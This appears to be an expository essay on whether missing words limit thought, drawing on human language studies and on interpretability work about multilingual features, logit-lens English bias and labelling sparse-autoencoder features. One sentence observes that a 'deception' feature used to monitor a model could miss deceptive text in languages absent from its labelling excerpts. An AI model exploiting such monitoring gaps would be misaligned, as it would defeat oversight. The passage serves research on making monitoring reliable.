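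Everett had earlier translated the same word as "all". He changed the translation partly because speakers accepted a sentence like "All the people went swimming" in the presence of somebody who hadn't gone. Critics replied that English speakers do this too. "Don't go there, everyone in town is sick" is a fair warning even if a few people are well. They also argued that a word derived from "big" need not mean "big" every time people use it. French *pas*, for example, comes from the word for a step, but it means "not" in a negative sentence.

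Enos offers a third reading, on which *'ogi* means "most" and Pirahã has no stronger word. Speakers would then use it for "all" as well, much as Nez Perce speakers use *o'qa* for "should". Sentences with "not" could help test this reading. Suppose that seven people out of ten went swimming, and a speaker denies that *'ogi* of them did. The denial is true if the word means "all" and false if it means "most". Enos notes that no one has examined any of Everett's alleged gaps in as much detail as Deal examined the Nez Perce case. An odd literal translation is weak evidence of a missing concept, and on the present evidence Pirahã speakers seem able to make general statements, even if their words don't exactly match the English ones.

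### Why vocabularies have gaps

Every language lacks single words for most of the things its speakers can describe. One explanation is that a larger vocabulary is harder to learn and remember, while one that is too small leaves listeners guessing. In *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, Kemp and Regier (2012) tested this idea on words for relatives and found that the world's kinship systems come close to the best possible compromise between simplicity and informativeness.

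They measured complexity as the smallest number of rules needed to define a system's terms from basic notions such as "parent" and "female". They measured informativeness by how well a listener could work out which relative the speaker meant, weighted by how often people mention each relative. A separate word for a rarely mentioned relative therefore adds complexity but little informativeness.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, applied a more general version to colour. They used data from 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, whose speakers had named 330 colour chips, and from American English. On their account an efficient vocabulary makes this quantity as small as possible:

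I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

M is the meaning the speaker has in mind, W is the word the speaker chooses, and U is the thing in the world, here a colour. People don't perceive or remember colours perfectly, so a meaning is a probability distribution over similar colours. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how much of the speaker's meaning the words preserve. I(W;U) is its accuracy, or how much the words reveal about the actual colour. β sets how much a bit of accuracy counts relative to a bit of complexity. When β is 1 or less, a single word for all colours is enough. As β grows without limit, every colour gets its own word.

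Suppose a speaker sees one of two similar shades of red, and their impression of which one they saw is right nine times out of ten. The language can use one word for both shades or a separate word for each. Let β be 2.

| Vocabulary | Complexity I(M;W) | Accuracy I(W;U) | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for both shades | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, speakers need both shades equally often | 1.000 | 0.531 | 1.000 − 2 × 0.531 = −0.062 |
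| Two words, speakers need one shade 1 time in 20 | 0.286 | 0.115 | 0.286 − 2 × 0.115 = 0.056 |

If speakers need both shades equally often, the second word is worth having. If they need one shade only one time in twenty, a single word for both is better, even though the shades are exactly as easy to tell apart. The rare shade has a lexical gap because speakers need it too rarely to justify its own word, though it would get one if β were 3.

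Zaslavsky and colleagues found that all the languages they studied lay near the theoretical limit, and that varying β alone could produce artificial vocabularies much like the real ones. Their formula fitted far better than a similar model that measured complexity by counting colour terms, with an average distance from the best possible vocabulary of 0.18 compared with 0.70.

The formula works less well where people don't confuse the things they are naming. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (Le, Lindeman and Alhama, 2025) notes that nobody mistakes an elder brother for a younger one, so for relatives M and U are effectively the same. A listener who hears the English word "brother" has a one-in-two chance of guessing which is meant, whereas Vietnamese has separate words. When M and U are the same, each additional bit of complexity adds exactly one bit of accuracy, so a language with one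 word for all relatives counts as optimal, as does a language with a word for each. Le and colleagues conclude that optimality in this sense isn't the same as usefulness. The theory can be used to show that a vocabulary is efficient, but not to determine how detailed it should be.

There is also direct evidence that need matters. In *Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages*, Khishigsuren, Mollica and colleagues examined more than a thousand concepts and found that the more often people use a concept, the more likely languages are to have a word for it. *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages* used 1,574 bilingual dictionaries to check 163 earlier claims that particular languages have unusually many words for some subject, such as horses in Mongolian, and confirmed 147 of them.

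Need is only part of the explanation. Levinson (2012), in a commentary on Kemp and Regier's study, observed that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape kinship systems. The Hopi need to talk about kivas, but they do so with a general word and some suffixes. So a missing word often means that speakers rarely need the concept, but it can also mean that they already convey it well enough in other ways.

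### What a clumsy label is evidence of

Human vocabularies fit what people need to tell one another, and people may rarely need to mention some of the distinctions that help a language model predict text. For example, a model might track whether a bracket opened several hundred words earlier is still open. English has no single word for that condition, but it can be described in a phrase. If need shapes vocabulary, as these studies suggest, many features should have labels that are accurate but awkward.

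The concession feature is a mild case. An explainer might describe it as "admitting a minor weakness in one's position in order to make the main claim more convincing". This is clumsy because English speakers seldom need to name the move. The clumsiness is evidence that everyday English lacks a word for the concept, but the phrase still expresses it.

Evidence of inexpressibility would have to look more like the Nez Perce case, in which the paraphrases people offer fail in particular situations and there is some reason to think that repairs will fail too. A researcher could look for such evidence by testing the label on sentences where a simple description is likely to fail. The feature might respond to "She admitted that the soup was cold, but only to insist that the chef was a genius", where someone other than the speaker makes the concession, or stay inactive on "I won't grant you that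 the hotel is overpriced", where the speaker refuses to make one. If the label predicts either case wrongly, the researcher can add a clause and test again.

If the corrections soon stop, the feature had a description, and the first label was just too short. Even if they never stop, the reason could be that the description is too long, as with the sand.

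## Whether language shapes thought in people

A phrase can usually make up for a missing word, but people without the word might still overlook the distinction it marks or find it harder to remember. Linguistic determinism, the most extreme view, is that people can't have a concept if their language has no way to express it. Linguistic relativity is weaker and comes in degrees. In its mildest form, it means only that speakers of different languages find different things easy to notice, remember or compare.

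If determinism were true, people could put every thought they had into their own language, which would help the effability principle. But speakers of different languages could have thoughts that they couldn't share, so translatability would fail, and effability would fail with it.

The claim that thinking requires language is separate from both views. Fraissler argues that one kind of thinking, reasoning, does require language, because reasoning means following rules and only language gives people what they need to do that. But Fraissler denies that any kind of relativity follows. People might need a language to reason, but not any particular one.

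### Sapir, Whorf and Hopi time

In 1929 Sapir wrote that people are "very much at the mercy" of their society's language, because its habits predispose them to interpret experience in certain ways. This is a weaker claim than that language determines thought, and it is compatible with Sapir's view that every language is formally complete. Benjamin Lee Whorf, who studied with Sapir and worked in fire prevention for an insurance company, went further. He described workers who were careful around full petrol drums but smoked near "empty" ones, which are more dangerous because they contain explosive vapour. He blamed the word "empty", but the drums also look empty, so the workers might have made the same mistake in any language.

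Whorf studied Hopi with a speaker living in New York, as ICT's *A tribe without numbers* recounts. His boldest claim, in an essay from the 1930s, was that the language had no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to time. In another essay, he argued more narrowly that English speakers say "ten days" just as they say "ten men", as if days were objects they could line up and count. According to Whorf, Hopi speakers would say that visitors left after the tenth day, not that they stayed ten days.

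In 1983 the linguist Ekkehart Malotki published *Hopi Time*, more than 600 pages on how Hopi speakers talk about time, including their words for units of time and a verb ending for the future. This refuted Whorf's sweeping claim that Hopi has no expressions for time. Whorf's defenders reply that he discussed Hopi expressions for days himself, and meant only that Hopi speakers don't treat time as a uniform substance that can be measured out. Even if they are right about the grammar, Whorf had little evidence about thought. He mostly inferred differences in thought from differences in speech. Testing whether language shapes thought requires a task that people can do without speaking.

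### Russian blues

Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. If words affect how people see, Russian speakers might be better than English speakers at telling a *goluboy* shade from a *siniy* one.

Earlier experiments had mostly tested memory by showing people a colour briefly and then asking them to pick it out from a pair. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, English speakers do better when one colour is green and the other blue, while speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the two colours have different names in Berinmo. The psychologist Steven Pinker found such results banal, because people who remember both a shade and its name have two chances of getting the answer right.

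Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, therefore removed the need for memory. Participants saw three blue squares, which stayed in view together until they pressed a key to show which of the bottom two matched the top one. There was always one right answer. In some blocks, participants also had to remember eight digits, to occupy their inner speech. In others they had to remember a pattern of black squares in a grid, which is about as hard but doesn't involve words. At the end, each participant sorted the blues into light and dark to show the researchers their own border between the two.

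With 21 people in each group, these were the average response times in milliseconds when the two bottom squares were similar:

| Speakers | Extra task | Blues on different sides of the border | Blues on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | None | 1,164 | 1,288 |
| Russian | Remember a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 |
| Russian | Remember digits | 1,325 | 1,260 |
| English | None | 900 | 914 |
| English | Remember a grid | 911 | 922 |
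| English | Remember digits | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were about an eighth of a second faster when the two bottom squares fell on opposite sides of the border between light and dark blue. English speakers had no such advantage, although they drew the border in almost the same place. The Russian advantage disappeared when the two squares were easy to tell apart, and also when the speakers had to remember digits. If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened their colour vision, remembering digits for a few seconds shouldn't have removed the advantage. Winawer and colleagues concluded that people use colour words while making the decision, even when the task doesn't call for them.

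The result doesn't settle whether the word or the perception came first. A critic quoted in BioEd Online's *Seeing blues* asked whether Russians might have a word for light blue because they already saw it as distinct. A more serious problem is that the effect hasn't held up well. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the task without the extra memory load and gave each pair of colours 40 trials instead of four. They found no advantage at the border between the two blues for 17 Russian speakers. Most of these participants had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states, so a second experiment in Moscow tested people who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. They were faster across the border between light blue and green, but not across the border between the two blues.

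Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the 2007 advantage came from the darker pairs, which are harder to tell apart. The Russian speakers in that study were slower overall, which would have exaggerated the difference. This alone doesn't explain why the advantage disappeared when people had to remember digits but not when they had to remember a grid. But an effect of an eighth of a second that didn't reappear with ten times as many trials per pair is weak evidence that words change what people see.

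Brain recordings had seemed to offer stronger evidence. Greek, like Russian, has separate words for light and dark blue. Thierry and colleagues found that an unexpected change between light and dark blue produced a larger electrical response in Greek speakers than a change between light and dark green. The response comes about a fifth of a second after the colour appears, probably too early for a deliberate choice of words. In *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) showed the same colours to Russian speakers. Their results were about three times as likely if the response did not differ between blue and green as if it did. In further experiments, the response depended on the brightness contrast between the colours and not on whether they had different names. Words could still have an effect later, when people attend to the colours and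 decide.

### Exact numbers without number words

Number is a harder case for the view that language has little effect on thought, because some languages have hardly any number words. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon tested seven Pirahã speakers, whose language was thought to have words only for "one", "two" and "many". He laid out a row of batteries and asked them to lay out the same number. They did well with two or three, but with larger numbers their accuracy was about 75% on the easiest version of the task and fell to zero on some harder versions. Gordon called this a "rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

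Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, returned to the Pirahã with more participants and a flat table. They first asked participants to match a number of spools of thread with the same number of balloons, then checked their words for quantities. When the researchers added spools one at a time, speakers used *hói* only for a single spool. When they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word therefore seems to mean something like "few", and Pirahã may not even have a word for "one".

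| How participants saw the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even row, with the balloons laid alongside | 54 of 56 |
| In a row broken into small groups | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a row that the researchers then hid | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's participants did worse on the easy tasks because the batteries rolled around on an uneven surface. The near-perfect scores in the first two rows count against determinism, because people who had no word for any exact number understood that one balloon too many was a mistake. But the scores don't show that they could think of exactly eight spools, because they could get the right answer by putting one balloon next to each spool without representing the total. On the harder tasks, where that was difficult, they estimated.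 Their answers were centred on the right number and their spread grew in proportion to it, with a typical error of about 15%, much like the answers of American students who estimate without counting.

The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have number words up to five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 of them. They could say which of two clouds of up to 80 dots was larger, and could add two clouds together and compare the total with a third as precisely as French speakers. On exact subtractions such as six minus four, they made more mistakes as the starting number grew, even though the answer was never more than two.

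These groups differ from French and American participants in much more than vocabulary. Everett's explanation, in Scientific American's *Don't Count on It*, is that the Pirahã don't need numbers. They fill a canoe until it is about to sink and never ask how many people will fit. Researchers have tried to separate language from culture by stopping people who have number words from using them. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2011) kept English speakers from counting by occupying their inner speech, and the speakers fell back on the same kind of estimation.

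A stronger test compares people within a single community. The Tsimane' of Bolivia have a full set of number words, but some adults know only a few of them. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, asked 30 adults to match a line of pebbles and raised the number until they began to estimate. Young (2022) reports in *We're only able to mentally represent an exact number* that people who could count beyond 40 switched to estimating at 28 pebbles on average, while those who could count only to somewhere between 6 and 20 switched at 7 on average and never later than 11. With one exception, nobody matched exactly beyond the highest number they could count to.

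This is the best evidence that number words do more than speed up thinking. Someone who can't distinguish fourteen from thirteen without a symbol for fourteen can hardly think about exactly fourteen. But the symbol doesn't have to be a word, and an abacus also works. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes Aboriginal Australian children whose languages lack words for large exact numbers, but who matched quantities as well as children in Melbourne by using spatial patterns. The limit isn't permanent either, since people can learn or borrow number words, as the Warlpiri did.

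Researchers can also easily underestimate a language's vocabulary. Linguists had reported that Awetý, spoken in central Brazil, had five or ten number words. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) found twenty, and the 12 speakers they tested handled exact numbers up to 20 about as well as Portuguese speakers did.

### Left and right, uphill and downhill

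English speakers usually describe where small objects are from their own point of view, such as by saying that a cup is to the left of a plate. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, say that the cup is uphill or downhill of the plate, using these words much like "south" and "north", even on a flat table.

The linguist Stephen Levinson and his colleagues tested whether this affects thought. They showed people a row of toy animals on a table, then had them turn round to face another table and "make it the same". If the animals had faced left, which was north, Dutch speakers usually made them face left again, even though left was now south. Tzeltal speakers usually made them face north.

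Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman objected in 2002 that language might not be the cause. They gave a similar task to English-speaking American students and varied the surroundings, for example by opening the blinds or putting a toy landmark on the tables. The students' answers changed with the surroundings, so Li and Gleitman argued that people's environment shapes both how they reason about space and how they talk about it. Levinson and colleagues replied that a student who points the animals towards a landmark isn't using compass directions, so the American results didn't reproduce the Tzeltal pattern.

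In 2011 Li, Gleitman and two colleagues gave Tzeltal speakers spatial problems that had only one right answer. The speakers easily solved those that required thinking in terms of their own left and right, and generally did better on these than on the problems that suited their language. The instruction "Make it the same" has no single right answer, so people have to guess what the researcher means by "same", and the way they usually talk is a natural guide. Language seems to affect which solution people choose first, but not which solutions they can find.

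### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

In all these experiments, researchers could explain in English how the other language works. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson noted that Whorf, too, used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean while claiming that the two languages embody very different pictures of the world. Davidson argued that the idea of a way of thinking wholly unlike ours makes no sense.

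Davidson began by identifying ways of thinking, or conceptual schemes, with languages. Two people have different schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other, so a wholly different scheme would be a language of which we could translate nothing. He considered two accounts of what would make it a language at all. The first is that it organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and if a language arranges the same things as ours, we can translate a good deal of it. The second is that it fits the evidence. Davidson thought that fitting all the evidence just means being true, so a wholly different scheme would have to be a set of sentences that are mostly true but untranslatable.

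To rule this out, Davidson used Tarski's work on truth. Tarski held that a good definition of truth for German must imply statements like this one:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence. Davidson concluded that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation, and so can't make sense of sentences that are true but untranslatable. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the fact that we can only explain truth in another language by translating it doesn't show that its sentences aren't true until we translate them.

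Davidson drew a milder conclusion about partial failures of translation. Suppose someone watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", which is a different kind of sailing boat. They may have misjudged the position of a mast, or they may use the word differently. To decide, we have to assume that they are right about most other things. Davidson thought there is often no sharp line between having different beliefs and having different concepts, but he accepted that we can make sense of a difference against a background of agreement. Deal could pin down the meaning of the Nez Perce suffix *o'qa* because she and the speakers agreed about blankets and camping trips. Davidson's argument therefore doesn't rule out single gaps of this kind, and one is enough to refute the effability principle.

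An AI model trained on human text is also a case of partial failure of translation. Most of what it writes is ordinary language, so researchers have plenty of common ground from which to investigate a feature they can't yet describe.

### What a missing word costs

The human evidence gives little support to determinism. People who lack a word can usually do the task some other way, and they can learn the word. Lacking the word seems to hinder them most when they have to remember something exactly or compare things they can't see side by side. The number experiments show this far more clearly than the colour experiments.

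A researcher who works through thousands of features is often in that position. To notice that a feature resembles one from the day before, they have to remember what the earlier one did, and "admitting a minor weakness in one's position in order to make the main claim more convincing" is harder to remember than *paromologia*. The experiments didn't involve labels, so they don't show how much a short name would help. If Whorf was right about the petrol drums, a short name like "sentiment neuron" can also stop people from checking what the neuron does, as "empty" did with the drums.

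## Features shared across languages and the language of their labels

A large language model learns from dozens of languages at once. It could learn separate concepts for each language, so that one feature responds to "small" and another to French *petit*, or one set that it uses for all of them. An English label naturally suits a feature that responds only to English text, but if a feature works the same way in every language, an English label may put its boundaries where English puts them.

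### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for concepts shared across languages in the company's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the same unfinished sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced part of the model with a network of 30 million features that roughly reproduces its computation, and traced which features led to each answer.

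In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features kept track of the language, using cues such as the opening quotation mark, and pushed the answer towards a word in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagram of every one. The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

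- They suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat. The model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- They replaced the features that track the language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

In the first two experiments, the new features came from an English prompt but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that they stand for meanings rather than English words. But the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal, far outside their usual range, before the answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method gives them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

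To see how common shared features are, they had Claude translate paragraphs into French and Chinese. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. The overlap was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

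Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used the same ratio on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. If two texts each activate 14 features and share 8, the overlap is 8 of the 20 distinct features, or 0.4. The overlap between an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it averaged 0.39 and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

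A feature can be active in many languages without representing a word's meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features most consistently active across six languages just before a model gave its answer. Many responded to the full stop or colon before the answer, and one responded to the word introducing it, such as "is" or German *ist*. High overlap in active features across languages is therefore, on its own, weaker evidence of shared concepts than the experiments on "small" and "hot".

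### Signs of an English core

Other researchers think the shared concepts lean towards English, which dominates most training data and made up nearly 90% of Llama-2's. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama-2 passes through English when it translates between two other languages. They used a technique called the logit lens. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison with an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there.

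A typical task was to translate French *fleur* into Chinese. In the largest version of Llama-2, which has 80 layers, the lens found no suitable word in the first 40. It favoured English "flower" from layer 41 to layer 70 and the Chinese word only in the last ten layers.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended this to whole sentences in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. As Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns, but no English versions of *du* and *le*. They then had four models write 720 sentences each and counted the words whose English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. For Mandarin, the share was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41% for Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

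A model's middle layers can favour a language other than English. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models bring different languages, as well as code, arithmetic, images and sound, into one shared space, which people can partly read through the model's main training language. Across 5,260 English and Chinese sentence pairs, translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama 3 read Chinese, the lens favoured the English continuation between layers 17 and 31. When Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, read English, the lens favoured Chinese in some layers.

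BLOOM, whose training data had a fairly even mix of languages, is the most informative case. The tokens closest to its middle-layer activations were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, but its activations for translations of the same sentence were still more similar than those for unrelated sentences. So a model can represent meaning in a form that is shared across languages but doesn't resemble the words of any of them.

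### Why the logit lens favours English

The logit lens can only answer in tokens, which makes it a poor tool for detecting a concept that belongs to no language. Suppose a middle layer represents the idea of a flower and nothing about language. After years' worth of English text, the vector for "flower" is likely to be a little closer to that idea than the vector for the Chinese word. Say that the lens gives them scores of 6 and 4. The probability of each token is proportional to *e* raised to its score:

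P("flower") / P(Chinese word) = e⁶ / e⁴ = e² ≈ 7.4

If every other token has negligible probability, "flower" gets 88% and the Chinese word 12%, so a modest lean towards English in the activation looks like a strong one.

The lens also doesn't show anything in the activation that has no effect on the next token. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely activations line up with token vectors, relative to how closely token vectors line up with one another. This ratio was about 20% for most of the model and rose to only 30% in the final layers. They concluded that Llama-2 works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and doesn't translate into English first.

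The token vocabulary matters too. In their tests, 55% of the French words were single tokens, compared with 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Chinese, for which they had chosen only single-token words, showed less of a detour through English when the task was just to repeat a word. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) could only sort tokens into English and everything else.

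*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three ways of reading the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer. The third ignored words and identified the language whose texts produced the most similar activations. The logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two did, but it isn't necessarily wrong. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it may hide an English stage that exists, and nobody has an independent record of the "true" internal language to check against.

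Experiments that change a model's output don't depend on reading its activations as words. Schut and colleagues computed a vector for a topic, such as animals, and added it to the activations to make the model write about that topic. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than those from sentences in the language the model was writing in. This supports the idea that models lean toward English, but the English vectors might work better because models have seen more English and represent topics more cleanly in it.

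Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied an activation from a good run on a different sentence.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying an activation at layer 16 switched the output to English, regardless of which sentence the activation came from. The content began to matter at layer 17. On a four-option reading test, copying the matching activation gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while the control activation never got far above chance. Switches between close relatives such as Ukrainian and Russian were rare and appeared only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found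 the same order in two other models and concluded that an English default comes before the content. However, the good runs behind the early switch were all translations into English. The result therefore shows that a model's output can switch to English at an earlier layer than to other languages, but not that a translation from Hindi to Chinese goes through English.

They also tried to produce the switch with sparse autoencoder features they had checked by hand. Copying whole activations put 76% to 97% of the outputs into English, whereas using the features left the share at 0% to 5%. A better autoencoder might do better, but someone who read every label in this one would find no feature responsible for the English default.

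Lindsey and colleagues' view fits these results best. They think that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features, and that English is the default output because the features for largeness connect more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones. On this view, the lean towards English comes mainly from how a model turns concepts into words. None of these experiments tested whether the concepts themselves follow English distinctions. Wendler and colleagues suggested studying this with methods from psycholinguistics, for example by using languages that have one word for two concepts.

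### Two labels for one feature

English speakers use "fish" for both the living animal and the food. Spanish speakers call the living animal *pez* and a fish caught for eating *pescado*. Suppose a feature responds to fish as food in any language, and the excerpts used to label it come from recipes and restaurant reviews. An explainer writing in English calls the feature "fish", while one writing in Spanish calls it "pescado". A scorer then tests each label on 20 excerpts, 10 of which activate the feature.

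| What the feature responds to | Test excerpts | Score for "fish" | Score for "pescado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish as food | The 10 inactive excerpts don't mention fish | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fish as food | 5 of the 10 inactive excerpts are about living fish | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| All fish | 4 of the 10 active excerpts are about living fish | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The first test doesn't distinguish the labels. The harder excerpts show that the Spanish label is better. But if the feature had responded to all fish, as in the last row, and the explainer had happened to be given only recipes, the Spanish label would have been too narrow.

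English can express the narrower concept as "fish as food", so the concept is translatable. But nothing in English prompts the explainer to draw the distinction, while a Spanish writer has to choose between *pez* and *pescado*. As with the Tzeltal speakers and the toy animals, language mainly affects which answer comes first. Excerpts in several languages would help, because an explainer who saw the feature respond to *pescado* but not *pez* could describe the difference in English.

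No published experiment appears to compare the scores of labels that explainers write for the same features in different languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* drew its excerpts from text in 15 languages, but each of the 540 features it labelled was specific to one language, so its results don't cover shared features.

Karne's study comes closest. Karne took existing labels from Neuronpedia and tested whether they held in other languages, choosing features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described a topic rather than a style or script. Serbian served as a control because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other exactly. The table shows how often a feature was inactive on a version with the same meaning.

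| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne had used English and Russian to select the features, which gave those languages an advantage. The selection favored neither Serbian version, though, and the two differ only in their letters. The feature was probably inactive in Serbian Cyrillic because that script is rarer on the web. Karne points out that a more general feature may respond when the expected one doesn't, so the model may not have lost the meaning.

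These failures have little to do with English vocabulary. A better label, "Olympic athletes, less reliably in Serbian", is easy to write once somebody has tested the feature on Serbian. The danger is greater for a label like "deception", because anyone using that feature to monitor a model could miss deceptive text in a language that the excerpts didn't include.

Some of the bias arises before the explainer starts. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders trained only on English text represent the features of other languages weakly or lose them altogether. An explainer can also keep habits from its early training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their activation-to-text model on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in short paragraphs with bold headings. The model kept that style through the rest of its training, although the style carries no information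 about the activation. A model first trained on Spanish summaries would presumably write in Spanish and distinguish *pez* from *pescado* without being asked.

### Do capable models end up with the same concepts?

The explainer's language would matter less if all capable models arrived at the same concepts. Huh and colleagues proposed something similar in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They conjectured that images and text are projections of one underlying reality, and that networks trained on either converge on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they grow and learn from more varied data. If so, a feature in a model trained mostly on English should have a counterpart in one trained mostly on Chinese. The feature would reflect a distinction in the world, and researchers could check its English label against a Chinese label for its counterpart.

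To test for convergence, researchers give two models the same items and compare how the models arrange them. Global measures compare the whole arrangement, and local measures check whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size alone can inflate the scores. They corrected for this by shuffling how items are paired between the models, which destroys any real agreement, and counting only the part of a score above the shuffled scores. After the correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. Models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

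The negative result is disputed. Comparisons of this kind often take the best match among many pairs of layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting for this selection can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures compare different kinds of things, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

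Shared nearest neighbours are evidence that models are converging, but they aren't enough to determine how to label a feature. Grilled cod might be the nearest neighbour of grilled salmon in two models, while the distance from both to a salmon in a river differs between the models. One model could then have a single feature for all three where the other has two. Even if the models' concepts were identical, they might not match the words of any human language.

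*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure doesn't determine what the structure represents. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature responds to fish and fishing lures. It might represent fish and sometimes respond by mistake, or it might represent "fish or fish-shaped objects" and respond correctly every time. The same question arises if two models share the feature. The explainer has to pick one description, and English has a single word only for the first.

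## Why most concepts lack definitions, and what a precise label can be

An explainer choosing between "fish" and "fish or fish-shaped objects" is in effect trying to define what a feature responds to. Philosophers have tried to define ordinary concepts since antiquity, but few of their definitions are accepted by everyone. *Schadenfreude* was an easy case because a short phrase matches it exactly. If most human concepts have no exact definition, many machine concepts may not have one either, and a label made of other words will only approximate those concepts.

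### Necessary and sufficient conditions

On the classical theory, a complex concept consists of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Classical Theory of Concepts*). Nothing falls under the concept without meeting every condition, and anything that meets them all falls under it. The stock example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. A married man fails one condition, an unmarried woman fails the other, and anyone who meets both is a bachelor.

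The theory is attractive because one list of conditions explains several things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people could learn a concept by combining simpler ones and classify things by checking them against the list, which would also determine what the word applies to. The theory would also have suited Katz, whose case for effability relied on all meanings being built from a shared stock of components.

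### Games, knowledge and furniture

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) asks what all games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win or lose. Chess takes skill, but ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, like those among relatives, some of whom share a build and others an eye colour or a way of walking. He called these similarities family resemblances. He rejected the reply that all games share the property of having at least one feature from a long list. He called this playing with words, like claiming that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

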